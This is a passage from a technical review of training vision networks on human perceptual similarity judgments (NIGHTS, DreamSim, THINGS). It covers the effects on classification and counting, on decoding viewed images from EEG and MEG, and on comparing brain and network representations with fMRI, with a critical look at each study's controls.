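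*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared models on how well people could interpret their features. Models that agreed more with people on high-level similarity tended to have more interpretable features, but agreement on NIGHTS was not significantly related to interpretability. The reported statistics imply that the paper compared only six models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

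Swapping the training dataset changes more than the level of similarity, however. NIGHTS labels are unanimous, while BAPPS and THINGS labels mostly rest on one or two votes, and the hinge loss gives doubtful labels the same weight as clear ones. The NIGHTS triplets contain about 40,000 different images, while 13,900 THINGS triplets use the same 1,854 photographs about 22 times each. Training on THINGS also gave poor results with the naive transform and far better ones with gLocal's safeguards, so its poor result here may reflect the training method more than high-level judgments.

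The ImageNet triplets are clean and varied, but pretrained networks already separate those categories well, so most of the triplets probably produced no loss and didn't change the network. They are therefore a weak test of whether extra training alone would help.

### Object counts and synthetic images

The improvement in counting may come from human votes that trained the network on number directly, rather than from transfer. Sundaram and colleagues suspect that it arises because many NIGHTS triplets contain different numbers of objects, and they point out that people consider number when they judge similarity, from about the age they can count. The small improvements on FSC147 and CARPK, whose images contain far more objects than any in NIGHTS, suggest that something carries over to larger counts, though it could be a sense of how crowded a picture is. The study doesn't test how much of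 the gain remains after tuning without the triplets that differ in number.

The NIGHTS images are also all synthetic, so tuning on them might help or hurt a network simply by exposing it to generated pictures. Sundaram and colleagues use SynCLR as a control because it learns entirely from generated images and captions (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data*). They argue that any further change in SynCLR must therefore come from the human judgments. SynCLR improved on counting and clothing and declined on photographs, as the other models did.

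This rules out first exposure to generated images as the main cause. It doesn't separate the effect of the human answers from that of the NIGHTS images, and SynCLR is an odd choice for separating them. Tian and colleagues generate several images from each caption and train SynCLR to treat them as matches, even when they differ in pose or layout. A NIGHTS triplet has three images from one prompt, and the tuning trains the network to tell them apart. The tuning therefore partly undoes SynCLR's pretraining. SynCLR's large gains fit this reading. Its accuracy rose from 68.1 to 86.1 percent on a shape's position and from 52.1 to 66.6 percent on a toy's viewing angle.

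Any sensible rule for ordering images from the same prompt might produce some of these gains. None of the swaps tests this, because none keeps the NIGHTS images and changes only the answers. Tuning on the same triplets, labelled by colour-histogram similarity instead of human votes, would test it. The study shows that tuning on NIGHTS changes these backbones consistently, and it gives good but incomplete evidence that the human votes are responsible.

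### Training on NIGHTS first

In *Beginning with You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed the order. They trained a CLIP image network that started with random weights on NIGHTS, using the same hinge loss, and then trained it with a text network on about 15 million captioned images. A control network skipped the NIGHTS stage. They tested both by zero-shot classification, in which the model picks the category whose name has the embedding closest to the image's.

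The network trained on NIGHTS first did better on 23 of 29 datasets, tied on one and did worse on five. On ImageNet it scored 18.9 percent against 15.1. It also did better on several datasets where tuning on NIGHTS after pretraining had hurt Sundaram and colleagues' models.

| Dataset | Random start | NIGHTS first |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 18.7% | 26.7% |
| Pet breeds | 11.6% | 17.2% |
| Textures | 10.4% | 14.3% |
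| CIFAR-100 | 33.0% | 35.9% |

Hu and colleagues also tuned the control network on NIGHTS after its caption training. It then agreed with people on 91 percent of the validation triplets, but the share of COCO photographs for which it ranked a correct caption first fell from 14.2 to 1.3 percent. The researchers conclude that human judgments work best at the start of training.

A simpler explanation for the collapse is that zero-shot tests depend on the match between image and text embeddings, and the late tuning moved the image embeddings while the text network stayed frozen. The tuning also changed the attention matrices directly, without LoRA to limit the change. Sundaram and colleagues used only image embeddings in most of their tests, so their classification losses of a few points are not directly comparable to this collapse.

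The gain from pretraining on NIGHTS is also hard to attribute to the human judgments. The control started from random weights, and almost any useful pretraining on images could improve on that. Hu and colleagues found the largest gains on datasets whose objects overlap with those in NIGHTS. This suggests that the images helped, since the human judgments don't include object labels.

Chance is another possible explanation. According to the paper, an unusually lucky or unlucky random start can shift ImageNet accuracy by several points, and the paper reports no repeated runs. A fairer control would train first on the same NIGHTS triplets with shuffled answers. The NIGHTS stage takes about three GPU-hours, but the caption training that follows takes about 3,800.

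## Decoding what a person saw from brain signals

If tuning on NIGHTS moves an embedding closer to the way people see, a person's brain activity should be easier to map onto it. Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*. They took a standard system that identifies which photograph a person was looking at from brain activity, and replaced its image model with the versions that Sundaram and colleagues had tuned on NIGHTS.

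### Picking one photograph out of 200

The EEG recordings come from a public dataset in which ten people watched a rapid stream of object photographs, each shown for 100 milliseconds. For training, each person saw ten photographs of each of 1,654 objects, four times each. For testing, they saw one photograph of each of 200 other objects, 80 times each. A single EEG recording is very noisy, so Rajabi and colleagues averaged the repeats, which left 16,540 training recordings and 200 test recordings per person.

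A frozen backbone turns every photograph into an embedding. A second, smaller network, the EEG encoder, turns each recording into a list of numbers of the same length. Training adjusts only the EEG encoder, using a contrastive loss like CLIP's, with recordings in place of captions. If $w_i$ is the encoder's output for recording $i$, and $v_j$ is the embedding of photograph $j$ in a batch of $N$, the loss for that recording is

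$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(w_i,\,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(w_i,\,v_j)/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the system gives to the photograph the person saw. Suppose the batch has three photographs and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.04, the value in the main EEG experiments. If the recording's similarity is 0.30 to the right photograph and 0.22 and 0.10 to the others, the right photograph gets a probability of 88 percent and the loss is 0.13. If the first similarity drops to 0.24, the probability falls to 61 percent and the loss rises to 0.49. A second term does the same in reverse, matching a photograph to its recording.

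In the test, the encoder embeds a recording, and the system ranks the 200 test photographs by their cosine similarity to it. Top-1 accuracy is the share of recordings for which the right photograph ranks first, and guessing would score 0.5 percent. The training data includes no recordings for the test objects, so the encoder can't succeed by memorising responses to them.

The table shows top-1 accuracy with one EEG encoder, NICE, and a similar encoder for MEG. In the first and last columns, each person has their own encoder. In the middle column, the encoder was trained on nine people and tested on the tenth.

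| Backbone | EEG, same person, untuned → tuned | EEG, new person, untuned → tuned | MEG, same person, untuned → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 46.0% → 54.2% | 11.4% → 11.5% | 16.5% → 18.9% |
| DINOv2 | 20.6% → 41.9% | 9.3% → 10.2% | 8.3% → 17.7% |
| CLIP | 28.6% → 42.5% | 7.9% → 11.4% | 10.6% → 19.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 36.2% → 49.6% | 8.6% → 10.8% | 13.9% → 18.4% |
| SynCLR | 44.2% → 58.4% | 11.0% → 12.4% | 16.8% → 23.2% |
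| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined | 47.3% → 55.0% | 12.9% → 12.8% | 18.6% → 21.9% |

When the encoder was trained on data from the same person, tuning the backbone raised EEG accuracy by 8 to 21 percentage points. Rajabi and colleagues repeated the test with three other EEG encoders, and tuning improved accuracy in all 24 combinations of encoder and backbone, by 4 to 22 points. The highest accuracy was 62.5 percent, with a tuned SynCLR, compared with 46.2 percent for the untuned SynCLR.

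Tuning on human judgments helped DINOv2 the most, but tuned DINOv2 still scored below untuned DINO, so the choice of backbone can matter more than the tuning. Accuracy also varied with the backbone in *Adaptive Cortically Constrained EEG-Vision Alignment for Zero-Shot Brain-to-Image Retrieval* (2026), which used a different decoding method and no tuned backbones. It ranged from 23.7 percent with DINOv2 to 56.7 percent with a DINO-trained ResNet-50.

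The MEG recordings come from four other people, who saw each photograph for 500 milliseconds. Average accuracy rose with tuning for all six backbones. It also rose in 22 of the 24 pairings of person and backbone, but with DINO it was unchanged for one person and fell by a point for another. The paper therefore slightly overstates the gain when it describes it as consistent across all participants. With only four people, the researchers did no significance tests.

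The gains almost disappeared when the encoder was tested on a new person. The combined model gained nothing, DINO gained 0.1 points and DINOv2 gained 0.9. Only the improvements for CLIP and OpenCLIP were statistically significant. If tuning brought the embeddings closer to something all human brains share, part of the gain should carry over to new people. But people's heads and cortical folds differ, as does the signal that reaches the electrodes, and accuracy in this test was so low that a shared component could easily go unnoticed.

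### Other kinds of human alignment

Rajabi and colleagues also tried backbones aligned with gLocal, the linear transform fitted to THINGS choices, and with Harmonization, which trains a network to rely on the parts of an image that people marked as important for recognising the object. These backbones did about as well as their unaligned versions and sometimes slightly better, but the gains were much smaller than those from NIGHTS.

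The wrong answers also differed. With gLocal, the top-ranked images tended to belong to the right object category, while with NIGHTS tuning they tended to match the correct image in colour, shape and orientation. Rajabi and colleagues conclude that the kind of human judgment used for training matters, and that EEG mostly reflects the mid-level properties that NIGHTS covers.

Training method also confounds the comparison, because gLocal leaves the backbone frozen and NIGHTS tuning doesn't. A fairer test would use AligNet models, which combine high-level judgments with training of the whole backbone. The Harmonization models are built on other networks, including VGG16 and ResNet-50, so their results aren't directly comparable with the table above.

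Still, other results suggest that human alignment is not a single property. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) measured how closely models matched people in learning tasks built on THINGS images. This match correlated with agreement on the THINGS odd-one-out choices (0.54 and 0.61 in two versions of the test), but not with a fine-grained 2AFC task. Its correlation with ClickMe, one of the sources of Harmonization's marked regions, was −0.48.

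### Whether the short exposure explains the gain

Rajabi and colleagues attribute the advantage of NIGHTS to how the brain data were collected. A person who sees a photograph for 100 milliseconds gets a first impression of its shape, orientation and colour, and the researchers argue that NIGHTS captures similar impressions. To support this, they analysed which parts of the EEG signal contributed most to the encoder's output. Encoders trained on NIGHTS-tuned embeddings relied more on the first 200 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, when the brain processes simple visual features. Tuning with gLocal produced no consistent shift.

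The MEG results do not fit this explanation well. If short exposure were the main cause, the proportional gains should have been smaller in MEG, where each photograph stayed on the screen for 500 milliseconds, five times as long as in EEG. But the gains were about as large, with accuracy roughly doubling for DINOv2 in both datasets and rising for the combined model by 16 percent in EEG and 18 percent in MEG. This is only a rough check, because the datasets also differ in participants, sensors and number of repeats, and 500 milliseconds is still brief.

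Chai, Cui and Wu (2026), in *What Should EEG Be Aligned To?*, suggest two reasons why simple visual properties are easy to decode from this EEG dataset. First, each photograph appears 200 milliseconds after the previous one, which interrupts slower processing. Second, averaging many viewings favours responses that arrive at the same moment each time. Early responses to edges and contrast do this, while later responses vary more in timing and partly cancel out. The second effect doesn't depend on how long the photograph stays visible, and it could explain why the gain persists in MEG.

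Accuracy depends heavily on how many viewings are averaged. The system built by Chai and colleagues picked the right photograph 43 percent of the time when tested on recordings averaged over 4 viewings, and 89 percent of the time on the standard test, which uses 80. It had slightly less training data in the 4-viewing test, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

An experiment could test the exposure account directly by showing the same people the same photographs for 100 milliseconds and for several seconds. The recordings would then be decoded into the embeddings of two versions of one backbone, tuned by the same method on NIGHTS and on THINGS. If Rajabi and colleagues are right, decoding should work better with the NIGHTS version at the short exposure. At the long exposure, the THINGS version should do about as well, mainly because of the later part of the signal.

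fMRI could add information about where in the brain the gain arises. On the same account, NIGHTS tuning should help most with activity in early and middle areas such as V1 to V4, and THINGS tuning with regions that respond to whole categories. Rajabi and colleagues plan to extend their work to fMRI but have not reported results.

### Similar gains without human judgments

Several 2026 studies reached higher accuracy without human judgments by using a different layer of the backbone as the target. In *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment*, Du, Dai and colleagues matched recordings to an intermediate layer of InternViT, a large vision network, and reached 82.6 percent on the same EEG test. They chose the layer by its results on the test photographs, so that figure is somewhat optimistic.

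Two earlier systems blurred or pixelated the photographs before embedding them, and reached 50.9 and 63.2 percent. Du and colleagues think the blurring worked by removing fine texture, which brought the embeddings closer to the level of detail in the brain signal. NIGHTS tuning may work in a related way, by giving more weight to layout and colour.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Visual Target Matters*, combined all 24 layers of a smaller InternViT and reached 84.8 percent accuracy on EEG and 46.0 percent on MEG. Averaging the layers gave 84.0 and 43.3 percent, so most of the benefit came from including the earlier layers. Accuracy dropped to 42.9 and 21.6 percent when they gave their system 24 copies of the final layer instead.

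They also show why the target limits what any EEG encoder can do. If $w$ is the encoder's output, $v_i$ the embedding of the right photograph and $v_j$ that of a wrong one, all of length 1, the lead of the right photograph is

$$w \cdot v_i - w \cdot v_j = w \cdot (v_i - v_j) \le \|v_i - v_j\|$$

If the two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.98, the lead can't exceed 0.2, however good the recording is. At a similarity of 0.5, the limit is 1. A good target therefore has to keep photographs well apart, and it also has to encode properties that the brain signal reflects. A target that recorded only average brightness might be easy to predict from EEG but would leave many of the 200 photographs nearly tied. Tuning on NIGHTS might help by spreading photographs out, by encoding more predictable properties, or both. Rajabi and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate these effects.

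Chai and colleagues trained a separate EEG encoder for every layer of eight frozen backbones, including versions of DINO and SynCLR tuned on the human judgments in NIGHTS, and compared the best layer of each backbone. In all eight, a middle layer did better than the last one, by 4 to 23 points.

| Target for the EEG encoder | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three hand-built descriptors (edges, outlines and colour) | 76.4% |
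| DINO, best layer, untuned | 79.1% |
| DINO, best layer, tuned on NIGHTS | 82.9% |
| SynCLR, best layer, untuned | 80.9% |
| SynCLR, best layer, tuned on NIGHTS | 85.7% |
| MAE, best layer, untuned | 81.7% |

Tuning improved DINO by 3.9 points and SynCLR by 4.9, compared with 8.3 and 14.3 in Rajabi and colleagues' study, but the untuned models also made fewer errors. Tuning removed about 18 percent of DINO's errors in this study and 15 percent in Rajabi and colleagues', and about 25 percent of SynCLR's in both. So NIGHTS tuning seems to provide something that choosing a better layer doesn't, although the two studies used different EEG encoders.

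Chai and colleagues also used LoRA to fit the backbones to the EEG recordings. This raised DINO to 83.4 percent and SynCLR to 84.6 percent, about the same as the versions tuned on NIGHTS. Training on other people's similarity judgments of unrelated computer-generated images therefore helped about as much as fitting the backbones to the participants' own brain signals. This is the best evidence so far that the judgments and the brain recordings have something in common.

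High accuracy on this test evidently doesn't require an embedding that matches human judgments. A decoder using three hand-built descriptors, which involve no training on images, reached 76.4 percent, compared with 47.3 percent for CLIP's final layer in the same set-up. The descriptors record the strength of edges at different angles and scales, the outlines of shapes, and the colours in each part of the picture. When this decoder was wrong, it usually picked a photograph with a similar texture, edge direction or colour. MAE, the weakest of Fu and colleagues' four untuned backbones on NIGHTS, also did better on this test than untuned DINO and SynCLR.

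### Easier to decode into versus more like the brain

A decoder can work with only the parts of an embedding that can be predicted from the recordings, as long as those parts are enough to tell 200 different objects apart. Saying that an embedding is more like the brain is a stronger claim, because the embedding should then predict the brain's responses about as well as another person's brain would, including responses in regions that contribute little to EEG.

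Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a procedure in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They look for the strictest kind of mapping that still accurately predicts one brain's responses from another's, then use that kind of mapping between the model and the brain in both directions. The decoding studies map only from brain to model, and most of their EEG encoders are nonlinear networks, so they would pass only part of this test.

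Some of the studies allow a comparison in the opposite direction, predicting brain responses from images. Chai and colleagues used linear models to predict the voltage at two electrodes at the back of the head. Predictions from the NIGHTS-tuned SynCLR layer reached a peak correlation of 0.75 with the measured signal, compared with 0.70 for the edge descriptor. Chai and colleagues didn't report a result for the untuned SynCLR, so the comparison doesn't show whether tuning improved the prediction.

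Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, used fMRI data from eight people who had each seen thousands of photographs in the scanner. Each person had also arranged the same 100 photographs inside a circle, placing similar ones close together. The researchers started with networks that already predicted each person's voxel responses, and trained them further to predict similar responses to photographs with similar DreamSim embeddings. A second loss term kept the predictions close to the original ones.

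The further training raised the average correlation between the networks' similarities and the person's own arrangement from 0.19 to 0.29, but made the voxel predictions 7.1 percent less accurate. When the researchers first adapted DreamSim to each person's arrangement, the correlation rose to 0.38 and the accuracy loss to 9.2 percent.

The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than it may seem. The original networks were trained only to predict the brain data, so almost any additional training goal would make their predictions less accurate. Matching the distances of an untuned DINO might have reduced accuracy as much, but the study did not test this. It tests whether a brain model can learn DreamSim's similarities, whereas Rajabi and colleagues asked whether DreamSim-style embeddings are easier to decode from brain signals.

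The same study also found, independently of any tuning, that the similarity of the measured fMRI responses to two photographs correlated only weakly with how close people placed them, at 0.15 on average. Noise in the scanner data accounts for part of this, and the networks' smoother predictions did slightly better. The people whose arrangements were most alike also did not have the most similar brain responses. If judgments and activity across visual cortex are only loosely related, training a model on judgments could bring it closer to those judgments without bringing it closer to brain activity.

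After training on the personalised DreamSim, the brain models matched people's arrangements better than the personalised DreamSim did on its own (0.38 against 0.31), so the brain data must have contained information about the judgments that DreamSim lacked.

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, also found that a network can match people's similarity judgments better without matching the brain better, and they used no such judgments in training. They trained networks from scratch on ImageNet but replaced its 1,000 categories with a handful of broad ones. In one experiment they defined eight categories by hand, one for each combination of natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. They then used representational similarity analysis to compare the networks with fMRI responses and with the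 THINGS choices. The eight-category network matched people's choices better than the 1,000-category network did, but the two matched higher visual cortex equally well.

Results were better when the categories came from a pretrained network. A network trained on as few as eight of these categories fit higher visual cortex as well as or better than the 1,000-category network, in both people and monkeys. It also agreed with the THINGS choices more than any pretrained model in the comparison did, including versions of DINO and CLIP. Broad object categories seem to matter for both the judgments and the responses of higher visual areas. But THINGS choices depend heavily on category, so these results are weak evidence about the appearance-based votes in NIGHTS.

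NIGHTS tuning would be expected to improve the fit in early visual areas, but the measure is not very informative there. Mehta and Bonner found that a network with random weights fitted the early areas of human cortex about as well as the trained networks did, and fitted monkey V1 better than any of them. A small gain from tuning would therefore be hard to detect.

Two models with equal scores for one brain region can still differ in how brain-like they are. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared models by their pattern of scores across regions. Models that tied for the best fit to one region had different patterns, and none matched a person's pattern as closely as other people's patterns did.

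The evidence supports the claim that tuning on NIGHTS makes an embedding easier for EEG and MEG decoders to predict when they are trained and tested on the same person, but it doesn't yet show that the tuned networks process images more as the brain does. A direct test would use the same linear method to predict fMRI responses from one backbone before and after tuning, then compare the accuracy in each brain region. None of these studies made that comparison.

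## Using a human-trained space to compare brains and networks

Encoding accuracy and representational similarity scores each summarize in one number how well a network matches a brain, so two networks can get the same score for different reasons. One might match the brain on whether a picture shows an animal but not on where the animal is, while the other does the reverse. To tell them apart, a researcher has to specify a change between images and check whether it has corresponding effects in the brain and in each network.

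A third embedding space, the reference space, can describe the change from one image to another. A linear model can then use the difference between the two images' embeddings in that space to predict how brain activity, or the activity of a layer of the network, differs between them. DreamSim is an obvious candidate for the reference space because its distances follow people's judgments of appearance and its embedding still contains category information.

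### Two routes to one prediction

Kamitani turned this idea into a score using category theory, which studies when different routes through a diagram lead to the same place. For two images, such as a hammer and a dog, Δ is the difference between their embeddings in the reference space. The method uses four linear maps, each fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The map $\Phi_B$ predicts the change in fMRI response from Δ, and $\Phi_M$ predicts the change in a network layer's activations. The map $\eta$ translates brain responses into network activations, and $\eta'$ does the reverse.

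There are then two ways to predict the change in the network. The direct route applies $\Phi_M$ to Δ. The indirect route predicts the change in the brain first and translates the result with $\eta$. If the brain and the network treat the change alike, the two predictions should coincide. The score for this direction is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\eta(\Phi_B(\Delta)) - \Phi_M(\Delta)\|}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\eta(\Phi_B(\Delta)) - \Phi_M(\tilde\Delta)\|}$$

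where $\tilde\Delta$ belongs to a different, randomly chosen pair of images. The top line is the average gap between the two routes, and the bottom line is the average gap after shuffling the pairs. Suppose the direct route predicts a change of (3, 4) in a network with two outputs and the route through the brain predicts (3, 2). The gap is 2. If the average gap is also 2, and shuffling raises it to 5, the score is 2 / 5 = 0.4. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1 is meant to be chance. Kamitani does the same in reverse, predicting the change in the brain directly and through the network, and averages the two results.

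The score can also cover a single property, such as brightness. Kamitani finds the direction in the reference space that best predicts the property and keeps only the part of Δ that lies along it.

In a simulation, Kamitani generated 1,500 artificial stimuli that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, scale, rotation and colour. The simulated brain encoded all five factors, and four simulated networks encoded different subsets. The table compares the new score with representational similarity analysis and with canonical correlation, which finds the best-matching pair of directions in two spaces.

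| Factors the network encodes | Representational similarity | Canonical correlation | New score, position | New score, other three factors | New score, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all five | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| position only | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| scale, rotation and colour | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| none | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

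Canonical correlation gives the second and third networks the same score, although they have no factor in common. Representational similarity separates them but doesn't show which factors each one lacks, whereas the single-property scores do. The comparison slightly favors the new method, since a researcher could also find the missing factors by testing whether a linear model can decode each one from each network.

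Working with differences also helps because fMRI signals shift between scanning sessions, and a constant shift cancels when one response is subtracted from another in the same session. When Kamitani added such shifts to simulated data, the representational similarity fell from 1.00 to 0.29, while the new score rose only from 0.04 to 0.06.

### Results with three reference spaces

The real data came from five people who viewed photographs of objects while in an fMRI scanner. They saw 1,200 training images once each and 50 test images, from other categories, 35 times each. Kamitani compared five brain areas (V1 to V4 and higher visual cortex) with eight layers in each of three networks: AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The 50 test images form 2,450 ordered pairs. Kamitani chose the analysis using the first person's data and applied it unchanged to the other four.

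The three reference spaces were DreamSim, DINOv2 and CLIP text, which is CLIP's embedding of captions that online workers wrote for each photograph. Averaged over all areas, layers and networks, the score was 0.58 with DreamSim, 0.70 with CLIP text and 0.85 with DINOv2. Scores varied little between networks. With DreamSim, for example, the three networks scored between 0.58 and 0.59.

Kamitani also examined 15 image properties. A ridge regression was first fitted to predict each property from each reference space, and the readout columns below give the share of variance it explained in images left out of the fit. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and negative values mean worse than that. The score columns give the two-route score, for which lower is better.

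| Property | Readout, CLIP text | Readout, DINOv2 | Readout, DreamSim | Score, CLIP text | Score, DINOv2 | Score, DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −0.04 | −1.24 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Colour saturation | 0.09 | −1.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Red–green hue | 0.21 | −2.28 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Blue–yellow hue | 0.26 | −1.86 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
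| Fineness of detail | −0.06 | −1.93 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Curved outlines | 0.03 | −2.26 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Amount of texture | 0.13 | −1.11 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Share of image the object fills | −0.29 | −3.25 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Real-world size | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Animal or not | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Place one could walk into | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
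| Can be held | 0.95 | −1.74 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Can be ridden | 0.94 | −2.09 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Metal | 0.95 | −1.52 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Natural material | 0.94 | −2.21 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

If a property counts as readable when its readout is above zero, all 15 properties are readable from DreamSim, 12 from CLIP text and 3 from DINOv2. DreamSim's advantage is largest for visual properties such as brightness and hue. CLIP text does much better on material and use, which captions tend to mention.

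Whether the image shows an animal got the best score in every space, between 0.37 and 0.40, and the best score of the six main properties in each of the five people. Its match was closest between higher visual cortex and deeper layers, while brightness and fineness of detail matched best between V1 and earlier layers. Kamitani shuffled the names of the six main properties 10,000 times and never got as strong a contrast between areas. Earlier studies found the same progression from early to higher areas, but they gave each layer a single score, so they don't show which image properties produce it.

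Kamitani does not use these scores to rank the reference spaces. The brain data and the three networks are the same in every comparison, and the reference space determines which image changes the score covers. On this reading, DreamSim's 0.58 means that effects in brains and networks correspond more closely for the image changes DreamSim captures than for those DINOv2 captures. If a space doesn't capture a property, a poor score for that property is little evidence about the brain.

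As a control, Kamitani removed the shared space, learned each property's direction separately in the brain data and in the network, and compared the two directions after translation. The overall score rose to 0.95, and individual properties scored between 0.78 and 0.95. In the case Kamitani checked in detail, the cosine between the two directions was typically below 0.15. Without a shared space, the brain and network directions labelled "animal" can represent different changes.

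### How low a score can get by chance

A score below 1 is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because in the simulation even a network without any of the five factors scored 0.57. The score is probably this low because one of the two directions is too easy to predict. If a network contains nothing about scale, both routes into it predict almost no change, so they agree and that direction scores near 0. The prediction of the brain's response fails and scores near 1, which makes the average a little over 0.5.

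Brightness is a similar case in the table. The captions contain almost no information about it (the readout from CLIP text is −0.04). Yet the "brightness" direction in that space scored 0.68, where lower is better, while real-world size, which the captions predict well, scored 0.75. The direction reflects some change in the captions, but not a change in brightness. Scores of around 0.7 are therefore poor evidence about the named property, and the clearly lower scores for animals are more informative.

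Even unrelated directions score below 1. For a single property, Δ is always a multiple of one fixed direction, so the two routes give $\alpha p$ and $\alpha q$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the change and $p$ and $q$ are fixed vectors. If $p$ and $q$ have equal length and are at right angles, and $\alpha$ follows a normal distribution, the score is 0.90. If the cosine between them is 0.15 instead, the score is 0.83. Most of the scores in the control without a shared space are about this large, as expected for unrelated directions.

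The fitting procedure also pulls the two routes together. Write the reference embeddings, brain responses and network activations for the 1,200 training images as the rows of matrices $W$, $B$ and $M$. Fitting a linear map from the reference space means multiplying by a matrix $W^{+}$ that depends only on $W$ and the penalty, so $\Phi_B$ is $W^{+}B$ and $\Phi_M$ is $W^{+}M$. The gap between the routes is then

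$$W^{+}B\eta - W^{+}M = W^{+}(B\eta - M)$$

The part in brackets is $\eta$'s error on its own training images. If $\eta$ reproduced those images' activations perfectly, the gap would be zero even if the brain data were pure noise. Kamitani used the 500 most correlated voxels for each network output. Without a penalty, a fit with 500 inputs explains about 42 percent of the variance in pure noise across 1,200 images, so part of the agreement could come from overfitting. This derivation is approximate, because Kamitani fitted $\Phi_B$ and $\Phi_M$ to differences between images and the fits may not all have used the same inputs.

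Shuffling the test pairs doesn't remove this effect, because the formula uses only the test images' reference embeddings, not measured brain responses to them. A stricter baseline would assign the training scans to the wrong images, refit all the maps and recompute the score. Overfitting alone would not easily explain why animals matched best in higher cortex and brightness in V1, or why this pattern recurred across people, so the pattern is better supported than the size of any one score.

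The scores also depend on the form of the maps. Kamitani replaced $\Phi_B$ and $\Phi_M$ with small nonlinear networks for one person and AlexNet. The order of the properties stayed the same in two combinations of area and layer, but the score for animals changed by as much as 0.30 in some combinations.

### Whether human judgments explain DreamSim's lead

The study can't show whether the gap between 0.58 and 0.85 comes from training on human judgments, because neither the main comparison nor the appendix includes DreamSim's backbones without the NIGHTS tuning. DINOv2 is not one of those backbones, and combining several networks could help by itself. Comparing DreamSim with CLIP text doesn't isolate the human contribution either, since people wrote the captions. DINOv2 is the only one of the three without human descriptions or judgments, but it differs from DreamSim in many other ways.

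It is also unclear which version of DreamSim the study used. Kamitani lists the embedding as having 512 dimensions, but the full combination of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP has 1,792. The single-backbone versions built on CLIP and OpenCLIP have 512, so the study may have used one of those. It may instead have used a compressed version of the full embedding, or the description may be wrong. If the space was a tuned OpenCLIP, the obvious control is the same OpenCLIP before tuning.

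DINOv2's readouts look more like a fitting problem than like missing information. A ridge regression with a strong enough penalty ends up close to guessing the average, which gives a readout near 0, so a value of −2 means that the penalty was too weak. The size of the embedding makes this worse. Each fit used about 960 images, and DINOv2's embedding has 768 numbers. With that many inputs and no penalty, the expected squared error on new images is

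$$1 + \frac{768}{960 - 768 - 1} \approx 5$$

times the variance that the embedding can't explain. A readout of −2 could then occur even if the embedding contained enough information to explain 40 percent of the property. With 512 numbers the factor is only about 2.1. The same penalty also shrinks a fit more when the embedding's values are small, and DreamSim's software scales every embedding to length 1. Other evidence supports this explanation. In the comparison by Igali and Shamoi, a DINOv2 model's distances between colours correlated at 0.58 with human colour naming, which would be impossible if the embedding contained no information about hue.

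A weak penalty does the most harm when the data are noisy, and the brain data for each training image came from a single viewing. Using brain activity predicted from DreamSim, Kamitani could pick the right one of two test images 70 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the brain area. With DINOv2, the accuracy was 56 to 59 percent, barely above chance. But DINOv2 predicted ResNet-50 and the vision transformer almost as well as DreamSim did, scoring 84 percent for both, while DreamSim scored 86 and 85 percent respectively. The DINOv2 embedding evidently contains much of what these networks encode, and it seems to do worse than DreamSim mainly on the noisy scans.

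In a further analysis of 10,000 combinations of area, layer, network, reference space, person and property, five measures of the fitted maps' and readouts' predictive accuracy together explained about 34 percent of the variation in the single-property scores. The reference space alone explained 25 percent, but added only 1.5 percentage points once those measures were included. DreamSim's lead on single properties therefore mostly follows from how well linear models can make predictions from it.

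Some differences remain unexplained. Real-world size can be decoded from all three spaces, and best from CLIP text, yet DreamSim scored 0.59 on it, against 0.75 and 0.81 for the other two. A fair test would compare DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP before and after tuning on NIGHTS, with the same number of dimensions and a penalty chosen separately for each space. The tuned and untuned models from Sundaram and colleagues would work for this.

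### Reference spaces built from THINGS choices

A reference space can also come directly from people's choices, with no network in between. The 66-dimensional embedding that Hebart and colleagues fitted to the THINGS triplets is one example. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, found a more compact version. They first turned the 4.7 million choices into a similarity for each pair of objects. If a pair appeared in $m$ triplets and people left the two together in $c$ of them, the similarity is

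$$s = \frac{c + 1}{m + 2}$$

A pair that appeared 8 times and stayed together 5 times gets a similarity of (5 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.6. The researchers then looked for a short list of non-negative numbers for each object, so that the dot product of two objects' lists reproduces their similarity.

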